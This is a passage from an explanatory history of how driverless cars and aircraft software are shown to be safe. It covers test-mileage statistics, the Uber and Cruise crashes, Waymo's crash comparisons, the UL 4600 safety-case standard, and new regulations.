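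Random driving is a better answer, because nobody has to imagine the scenarios first. If the test drives resemble customers' driving, 1.5 million km without a false braking puts an upper bound on the combined rate from all triggers, known or unknown. But this is practical only when the target allows the event fairly often. To show fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million km, a company would have to drive 300 million km without one.

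Companies therefore look for ways to drive less. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the car supplier Continental funded, examined many such methods and found that each had gaps and none could fully replace road testing. They quote a draft ISO document which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving as Level 2 systems. The usual calculation gives higher levels a distance that no company could drive, so the draft figure seems to reflect how much driving companies can manage. Simulation can supply many more kilometres, but *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, the industry group ASAM's comment on a draft of the standard, notes that SOTIF does not explain how to combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads.

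A company can also shorten the test by estimating how often dangerous behaviour leads to harm, as in the false-braking calculation. Putze and colleagues object that the 2022 example takes such probabilities from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. The braking calculation assumed that one false braking in ten causes a collision. If the camera mostly fails under bridges on busy roads, where another car is usually close behind, the proportion might be four in ten. The system could then brake falsely only once every 2 million km, and the test would grow to 6 million km. The company cannot know this until it has found the triggers, which is part of the test's purpose. The example also considers only one dangerous behaviour at a time. If braking too sharply for a real obstacle can cause the same kind of collision, the two behaviours have to share the allowance.

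The clause on monitoring after sale is a partial remedy. A million cars, each driven 12,000 km a year, cover 1.5 million km in little more than an hour, so a manufacturer that recorded false braking could soon learn far more about it than from any test programme. But customers and the drivers behind them would bear the risk while the manufacturer learned which shadows make its cars brake.

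## Driverless cars on public roads without a standard, 2016 to 2026

Carmakers had relied on drivers to cope with faulty electronics, but a car without a driver needs another safety argument. When companies began testing driverless cars on public roads, ISO 26262 covered only faults, the SOTIF specification did not exist yet, and American regulators had no safety standard for automated driving. Each company therefore chose its own evidence, and distance driven was the easiest to collect.

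### Miles driven

From 2009 to 2015, the cars in Google's project, which later became the company Waymo, drove themselves for about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators ready to take over. They had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough to show that such cars were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes about

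$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, and a company wanted to measure that rate to within 20%, it would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to suggest a lower injury rate. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That was right about deaths but a little too pessimistic about injuries. Human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries over that distance, so a fleet that caused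 none would have strong evidence in its favour.

A larger problem with test miles is that an operator was usually in the car. A clean record shows that the car and its operator were safe together, which is reassuring only if an attentive operator stays in the car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. Nothing in the car had broken.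 Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. In SOTIF terms, this was a known hazardous scenario.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact.

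Uber's case for testing on public roads depended on operators catching whatever the software missed. The company had good reason to doubt that they would. In the eleven months before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though it rarely checked the in-car videos. In autumn 2017 it also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

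Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed to it. It also blamed Arizona, which did not require companies to apply before testing a car with an operator inside.

In 2015 SAE International published guidelines for testing automated cars on public roads, including how to train and supervise operators. They were voluntary, and no official in Arizona would have asked Uber whether it followed them.

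Uber later reran the crash in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is good evidence that Uber fixed that problem, but much weaker evidence of how the software would behave in situations its engineers had not thought of.

### How often a human took over

California requires companies that test automated cars to report each year how often the operator or the software disengages the system. The figures appear to measure safety, since a car whose system disengages less often presumably drives more safely.

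Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota, and a colleague criticized these counts, and the NTSB repeats their criticism. A company can lower its count by choosing easier roads, or by letting the car continue where a more cautious company would have it hand over control. The more cautious company then has a higher count, even though its testing may be safer.

The Tempe crash shows another weakness of takeover counts, which is that they include only the takeovers that happen. In Tempe, the danger came from a takeover that happened too late. An inattentive operator would take over less often, which would improve a company's figures until there was a crash.

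Takeovers are more useful to the developer than to outsiders, who usually see only how many there were. Kalra and Paddock describe how companies analyse each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. If the roads and the rules for operators stay the same, a falling number of would-be crashes is reasonable evidence of improvement. But the analysis depends on guesses about what other road users would have done.

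### Voluntary self-assessments

In 2017 NHTSA invited companies to publish safety self-assessments covering 12 areas, such as how a car detects objects, what it does after a crash and how the company tests it. NHTSA gave little advice on how to achieve safety in these areas and did not approve or evaluate the assessments. It said they were meant to show the public that companies were considering safety.

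By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 companies had filed a safety assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California. The assessments varied widely in detail and even in the topics they covered. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, quotes an NTSB investigator who said they often amounted to "marketing brochures". Uber filed its first assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. Laing (2020) reports in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that the company promised to publish more safety information in an update in August 2020.

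A self-assessment can reveal which hazards a company has considered, and it gives critics a statement to hold the company to. It can't show that the company's precautions are adequate, because nobody independent has to check them.

Pennsylvania's experience, though it covers only six companies, suggests that checking would have helped. After the Tempe crash, the state introduced a voluntary permit for testing, and its officials reviewed the applications. All six companies testing there applied, and each had to supply more documents or explanations before it got a permit.

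The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. According to Insurance Journal (2019), NHTSA promised to review the recommendations carefully and reminded the public that every vehicle on the road needed a fully attentive operator. The reminder offered little reassurance, because the operator in an earlier crash had been watching television. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes, so it learned more about what happened on the road than about the reasons for expecting a car to be safe.

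### Shared principles and company safety cases

In July 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published *Safety First for Automated Driving*. They set out 12 principles, worked out the abilities a car would need to satisfy them, and described ways to design and test for those abilities. Their overall aim was a "positive risk balance", in which automated cars cause less harm than human drivers.

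The paper showed that competitors could agree on much of what a safety argument should cover, and ISO used it as the basis for a technical report in 2020. But it contained no evidence about any particular car and set no thresholds for a car to meet. Uber, Waymo and Cruise, which were among the companies closest to running cars without drivers, did not help write it.

Some companies designed their own safety cases. Uber published a framework in 2019 whose main claim was that its cars were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supported this with five narrower claims, including that the cars drove proficiently and responded safely to failures. Waymo published an account of its approach in 2023. On its safety data site, Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective and says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

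A safety case is better suited than a count of miles or takeovers to deciding whether to remove the operator, because a company can use it to explain why its evidence applies to a car that has not yet driven without one. If Uber had written a safety case before the Tempe crash, someone would have had to defend the assumption that a lone operator would stay alert. But the companies that wrote safety cases mostly published the structure of their arguments and kept much of the evidence private. Each company also decided for itself whether its argument was convincing. UL 4600, a standard for such arguments, did not appear until 2020.

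### Cruise and its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In spring 2023 it reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. This was better evidence than test miles because no operator was in the car. But a million miles is too few to judge serious crashes. By Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers have 0.39 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone per million miles, so Cruise would have needed nearly 8 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars did no worse.

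On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Behaviour after a crash was already a familiar subject, as one of NHTSA's 12 areas, even if this scenario was new.

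Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that they had planned to show a video of the crash instead of describing it, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive officials, but criticised its leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

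California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission and a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, its parent company, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

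In a crash comparison, the Cruise crash counts as one collision, just as it would if the car had not dragged anyone afterwards. Regulators needed the details to judge whether the cars were safe, and they depended on Cruise to provide them.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has since gathered much better evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

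| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

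Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records. It adjusts the human figures to match where its cars drive, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

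Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. The human benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. Errors in the benchmarks could therefore change the size of the reduction considerably, though they would have to be very large to reverse it.

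The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car that drove as well as a sober, attentive person would do better than average. The average is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer overall, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a good taxi driver needs a stricter one.

The figure for serious crashes depends on police reports, which Waymo has to request. If it cannot get one in time, it marks the severity as unknown. Only about three cases are known, so a few more could noticeably change the result.

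Waymo has an interest in how these comparisons turn out. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it refocused the site in June 2025 on the most severe outcomes because they measure safety directly. A company that picks its measures after seeing the data could choose flattering ones. But Waymo still lets people download its figures for minor crashes, and other researchers can check its work against the reports NHTSA publishes.

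TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also offers some outside support. It describes an independent study linked to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's site quotes the institute's research chief under the heading of research partners, but insurers have good reason to want an accurate crash rate.

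Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but this does not settle the question about deaths, because their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Counting this death against Waymo raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which blameless drivers were hit.

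### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

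Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and that Waymo had paused its freeway rides nationwide before starting to bring them back in late July. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo has again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, but its taxis still give more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

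The ban does not contradict Waymo's statistics, because the human benchmarks exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers only in November 2025. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where other cars move much faster and construction workers may stand close to traffic.

Crash statistics also leave out near misses. If a car drives into a construction zone and hits nobody, the distance still counts toward its crash-free miles. The DMV looked at the behaviour instead, and reasonably decided not to wait for an injury. The repeated incursions suggest that construction zones were a triggering condition that Waymo had found but not fixed.

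Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Since most changes are presumably improvements, the older miles may make the current cars look worse than they are. But an update can also introduce a rare new fault, which would be slow to show up in the crash rate.

### Why crash data arrive after deployment

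A company cannot collect this kind of evidence before it removes the operator, because an attentive operator prevents some of the crashes the company wants to count. Simulation can estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Even after the operator leaves, serious crashes are so rare that only a large service drives enough to measure their rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, a company needs about 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than human drivers. By October 2023 Waymo had driven 7.14 million. That was enough to show a much lower rate of injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human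 benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, used 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types, which takes more driving because each type is rarer than crashes as a whole.

Passengers and other road users bear the risk during testing. Over 14 million miles, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about six serious crashes. A company can reduce this risk by starting with a few cars at low speed, as Uber did when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. But a car driving such a loop day and night would need about 65 years to cover 14 million miles, and the company would learn very little about how it performs on faster roads.

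## UL 4600 as a standard for the safety argument, 2020 to 2026

When companies wrote safety cases for their driverless cars, each decided for itself whether its argument was convincing. In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit best known for its standards for electrical goods, published UL 4600, a set of rules for judging these arguments. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL 4600 does not tell companies how to design a car or set a test for the car to pass.

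Companies were still trying different sensors, computers and methods of testing, and none had sold a driverless car to the mass market. If UL 4600 had required a particular sensor, its drafters would have had to guess which design would be safest. But every company needed to explain why its car was safe, whatever the design.

### From a first draft to the third edition

Work on UL 4600 began in April 2018, about five weeks after the Uber crash in Tempe. Mike Wagner, the head of Edge Case Research, an autonomous vehicle safety company, gave a talk at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Deborah Prince, who managed standards at Underwriters Laboratories, then spoke to him about writing one. Koopman was Wagner's chief technology officer.

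Underwriters Laboratories announced a draft of UL 4600 in March 2019, while it was still forming the panel to revise and vote on it, according to *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). The panel could start by criticising a complete text, which probably helps explain why it finished in about a year, while the committee for DO-178C took seven. Starting from a complete draft also gave one small company a lot of influence over the result.

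The panel that voted on UL 4600 had 31 experts according to Mobility Engineering, and 32 voting members according to Yoshida (2020). They came from developers such as Uber, Aurora and Argo AI, as well as suppliers, insurers, universities, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. The panel received hundreds of comments from outsiders. The draft it voted on, dated 13 December 2019, is almost identical to the first edition, according to the catalogue entry for *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019*.

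The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) is the non-profit that now maintains the standard, and its *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists changes to the requirements for risk assessment, sensors, and getting in and out of the vehicle safely. Another panel had begun a separate standard for driverless trucks, but its members decided that trucks and cars were similar enough to share one. The third edition, in March 2023, covered trucks mainly by adding examples (ULSE, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

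The third edition also expanded the requirements for what happens after a crash. According to ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), the additions included hazards from vehicle functions that switch on after an incident. Seven months later, a Cruise car in San Francisco began to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. These additions might have prompted an engineer to consider that danger, but Cruise had already designed the car by then.

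### What the safety case must contain

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from 00-56, the British defence standard that had given contractors too little guidance. UL 4600 provides far more guidance, and its first edition runs to 281 pages, mostly lists of things to consider.

The core of UL 4600 is a series of numbered clauses, each stating a requirement for the safety case. Below each clause is a list of "prompt elements", topics that may bear on the requirement. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the drafters labelled each prompt mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marked some as pitfalls. Koopman describes the standard as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They include whether lightning might strike a moving car and whether the car can detect black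 tyre treads on fresh black asphalt.

A developer doesn't have to answer every question. The developer of a van that carries only parcels, for example, can explain that it will never have passengers who need to get out in traffic. The drafters also expected developers to add hazards that the lists leave out.

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires some specific work, such as keeping a log of hazards, but allows developers to use any reasonable method to find them. This is looser than ISO 26262, which recommends particular methods for each safety level.

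UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out, whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. One company could aim to match the average human driver and another to cause a tenth as many deaths, and both could conform. The standard does highly recommend adding up the risks from all hazards, which would prevent a company from showing that each hazard is acceptable on its own while ignoring an unacceptable total.

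The standard also leaves out test operators. ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) limits the scope to vehicles that drive without human supervision and excludes whether a human driver stays vigilant. So although the project began soon after the Tempe crash, UL 4600 does not cover the assumption that failed there, that the operator would watch the road.

### From a topic to a claim, evidence and an indicator

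ULSE outlines an argument that a car will not hit pedestrians, in which the car steers around any pedestrian it detects and stops if it can't. The argument depends on how well the car detects pedestrians, so a company using it also needs to make a claim about detection.

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft of UL 4600, the standard requires a developer to give at least two figures to support the claim that the car perceives its surroundings acceptably. These are how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist.

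Say the company claims that its car misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 (the figures in this example are invented). In tests, the camera misses one in 100, and so does the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the two sensors fail independently, the chance that both miss the same person is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

This meets the target, provided the sensors fail independently on the streets where the car will drive. UL 4600 requires the company to keep checking such claims with safety performance indicators, or SPIs. Koopman and Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured value that engineers compare with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. The camera's miss rate alone is not an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends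 on how well the other sensors work.

The company might set three indicators. The camera should miss no more than 1% of pedestrians, the lidar should miss no more than 1%, and the lidar should also miss no more than 1% of the people whom the camera has missed. Now suppose that the first two hold in service but the third comes out at 20%, perhaps because heavy rain affects both sensors. The chance that both miss the same person is then

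$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{500},$$

which is 20 times worse than the company claimed, although each sensor works as well as it did in the tests. The company has learned this without waiting for a crash. It can keep its cars off the road in heavy rain while engineers look for a remedy, and it has to correct the safety case.

The third indicator is hard to measure because the car has no record of a person whom both sensors miss. The company could have people review a sample of the recordings, or count the pedestrians whom the car detects only at close range, but either method would miss some cases. More generally, Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can show that a claim is false when it is violated, but cannot show that the claim is true by staying within its threshold.

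### Warnings before crashes

The pedestrian indicators are leading indicators, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Collisions are lagging indicators. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing the two kinds to check whether the early warnings predict crashes.

A count of how often cars enter closed construction zones would make a good leading indicator, because it would include incidents like Waymo's, in which nobody was hurt.

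Koopman and Kane consider a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, which a single incident does not refute. Over that distance, a fleet whose true incident rate is exactly the permitted one has about a 26% chance of two or more incidents but only a 2% chance of four or more. Because such incidents are rare, the company has to combine data from the whole fleet, and it should decide beforehand how many incidents would count as a violation.

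Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, support using indicators but doubt that any set of them can be complete. A safety case contains too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late to act on. They propose a second layer of monitoring, which would report any loss that occurred without a warning from the lower-level indicators. This would help a company improve its indicators, but in some cases only after a crash.

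### Who checks the argument

The panel's biggest dispute was over who should decide whether a company conformed to the standard. *New Standard, UL 4600, addresses evaluation of autonomous products* (2020), a blog post, quotes a press report of the argument. Some companies wanted to certify themselves, as American carmakers always had, while others on the panel wanted an outside body to do it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes had strengthened the case for an outside body, because Boeing's own employees had carried out inspections on behalf of the FAA.

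The panel compromised by requiring an independent assessor, who may work for the company. The company has to explain credibly why this person is free to make an honest judgment. Koopman and the other drafters had earlier considered outside assessment essential, partly for transparency, but Koopman accepted the compromise as a first step. "If it doesn't work, we can fix it next year," he said. The second edition revised the passages on assessment, but in 2023 ULSE still described conformance as involving self-assessment and independent assessment, without requiring an outside assessor.

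In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. The development team uses its own expertise to judge the technical substance.

In the pedestrian example, an assessor should notice if the company gave no evidence that the camera and lidar fail independently. That is an improvement on a safety case that only lists documents. But if the company gave weak evidence, the people most likely to judge its quality would be the engineers who had relied on it.

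The assessor reports how far the company has met the requirements but does not include the safety case. The company can keep even this report private, so outsiders may never learn the result. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

### Whether the standard came too early

Some people thought 2020 was too early for a standard and that one would lock in outdated technology. Koopman answers in the FAQ that UL 4600 requires no particular technology or design. He also expected a new edition every year or two. He says companies can use an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance, so they don't have to keep rewriting their safety cases.

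The standard's history supports what Koopman said about technology. The first three editions appeared within three years, and the panel added trucks without redesigning the standard. If the company in the pedestrian example replaced its separate camera and lidar programs with one neural network, it would have to write a new safety argument, but UL 4600 would not forbid the change.

His reply is weaker on whether anyone knew enough in 2020 to specify a good safety case for a driverless car. The standard's scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete and well-formed safety case. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still have an inadequate argument, so a regulator can't treat conformance as proof that the argument is good, let alone that the car is safe.

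Even the word "necessary" is stronger than the public evidence supports. The drafters could draw on long experience with other safety-critical systems, but they had no data showing that driverless cars with UL 4600 safety cases crash less than others. Under a strict definition, UL 4600 is premature codification. It is a fairly mild case, because most of its requirements make engineers answer a question. An unnecessary question wastes some of their time, which does less harm than an unnecessary design rule that could keep a safer car off the road.

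Frequent revision helps only if the panel finds out what went wrong. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) invited anyone to propose changes at any time, which helps. But companies may keep their safety cases, indicator data and assessment reports to themselves. The panel then has to rely on what its members choose to share, and may not hear about a requirement that a company met without making its car any safer.

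The standard may matter in court whether or not companies adopt it. BLG's *This is NOT a test* (2020), an article by a Canadian law firm, calls UL 4600 "essentially a standard of care". After a crash, lawyers could use it as they used the MISRA guidelines against Toyota, by asking a driverless car company why it had ignored a hazard listed in the published standard.

### Who claims to follow it

An undated ULSE page, *Autonomous Vehicles*, states that manufacturers and taxi companies have worked to create safety cases using UL 4600, but it names none of them. One of the more explicit claims comes from Einride, a Swedish company that operates driverless trucks, which says it develops its technology in accordance with UL 4600 and other standards, according to EVMagz. The testing company TÜV SÜD was also reviewing how Einride manages safety when it changes its system, but not whether Einride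 conformed to UL 4600.

Other companies have brought in outsiders without making that claim so directly. Demaitre (2025) reports in *Gatik gets independent safety assessment from TUV SUD for autonomous logistics* that TÜV SÜD audited the safety case evaluation for Gatik's driverless trucks. Torc, another truck developer, says it will not launch without a driver until a third party has endorsed its safety case. The third party examines whether the evidence for each claim is good enough, which goes further than the audit UL 4600 requires.

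Aurora had a seat on the UL 4600 panel, and its chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, had been one of the panel's first members when he worked for Uber. But the audit that Aurora publicised used an industry guide to safety management instead of UL 4600. Such an audit examines how a company handles safety, not its argument that a particular vehicle is safe.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard". Waymo has therefore not publicly relied on UL 4600 for its safety case, yet it has the best public safety record of any driverless car company. This suggests that a capable company can manage without the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is useless, since Waymo also uses a safety case.

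UL 4600's ideas may have spread further than formal conformance to it. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) uses the term "safety performance indicators", though Motional could have taken it from aviation. ULSE reported in 2023 that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

### Safety cases in law

UL 4600 is voluntary, but several governments have begun to require something similar. A 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document why their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Approval authorities audit the manufacturers' safety management and test their claims.

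Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, sets a target level of safety, which UL 4600 does not. Ministers must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter comparison than the average driver. Later regulations are to set out much of the detail about what evidence a manufacturer must submit. The Act also makes it a crime to give officials false safety information or to withhold safety information from them, the kind of conduct that got Cruise into trouble in the United States.

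The United Nations went further and made the safety case the basis of approval. On 24 June 2026 its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It consists of two texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another that can also suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The second text is not binding in a country until that country puts it into its own law.

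According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that the car can do all of the driving safely. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars in service and report on them. UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system must pass an audit and that simulations must meet strict credibility criteria.

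The drafting took about ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but did not produce a single performance measure for cars to meet. Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach makes sense for a technology that is still changing, but it leaves authorities with difficult judgments. Officials in two countries could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk was reasonable, even though the UN wanted to prevent fragmented national approaches. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of a framework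 that would need refinement.

A US bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation, according to Smart Cities Dive. In written testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) warned that companies could put cars into commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

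This is a serious weakness, because NHTSA might well ask for a driverless car's safety case only after a crash, just as it investigated Toyota's throttles only after drivers complained. If no official reads the argument before the car goes into service, the company's own assessor may be the last person who could find a mistake in it. The bill's supporters could reply that NHTSA would at least have the argument when it investigated, which it did not have with Toyota.

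A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, still listed it as in committee in August. Legislators agree more about trucks. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles travelling between states, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

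Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also been working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Such rules would apply to the car rather than the safety argument. Officials could enforce a rule against entering closed construction zones much more easily than they could judge a long safety case, but they can only write rules about hazards they already know.

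## Machine learning in aircraft, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 aviation regulators had been approving software for more than 35 years, and DO-178C gave them a settled way to do it. Companies then began to propose neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the outputs match a set of examples. DO-178C does not fit them well, because it is based on engineers writing down what a program should do and then writing code that does it.

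EASA, the European regulator, set up a task force on AI in October 2018, according to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025). The FAA started a few years later. As of early December 2026, the standard that both regulators hope to use is still a draft.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

In an early study by EASA and the company Daedalean, a network meant to detect aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the training pictures showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon.

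Under DO-178C, the developer would start with a requirement to detect aircraft and refine it until a programmer could turn it into code. But nobody can write a description that separates every helicopter from every cone, at any angle and in any light. The developer supplies example pictures instead, so part of the requirement exists only in the data. If none of the pictures shows a cone, a reviewer could miss the gap even after reading every written requirement.

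The developer would next trace the code to the requirements. A network's code is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The same code could run a good network or a useless one, depending on the weights. Nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement, so tracing cannot reveal behaviour that no one asked for.

Code coverage can reveal untested branches in an ordinary program, but it also fails for neural networks. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons, its basic units of calculation, to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Testing one picture of a helicopter would be enough, even though it wouldn't show how the network handles cones.

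DO-178C remains useful for checking that the aircraft's computer does the network's arithmetic correctly. But a network can misclassify an object even when its arithmetic is correct, as presumably happened when the network labelled the cone as a helicopter.

### What EASA asks for instead

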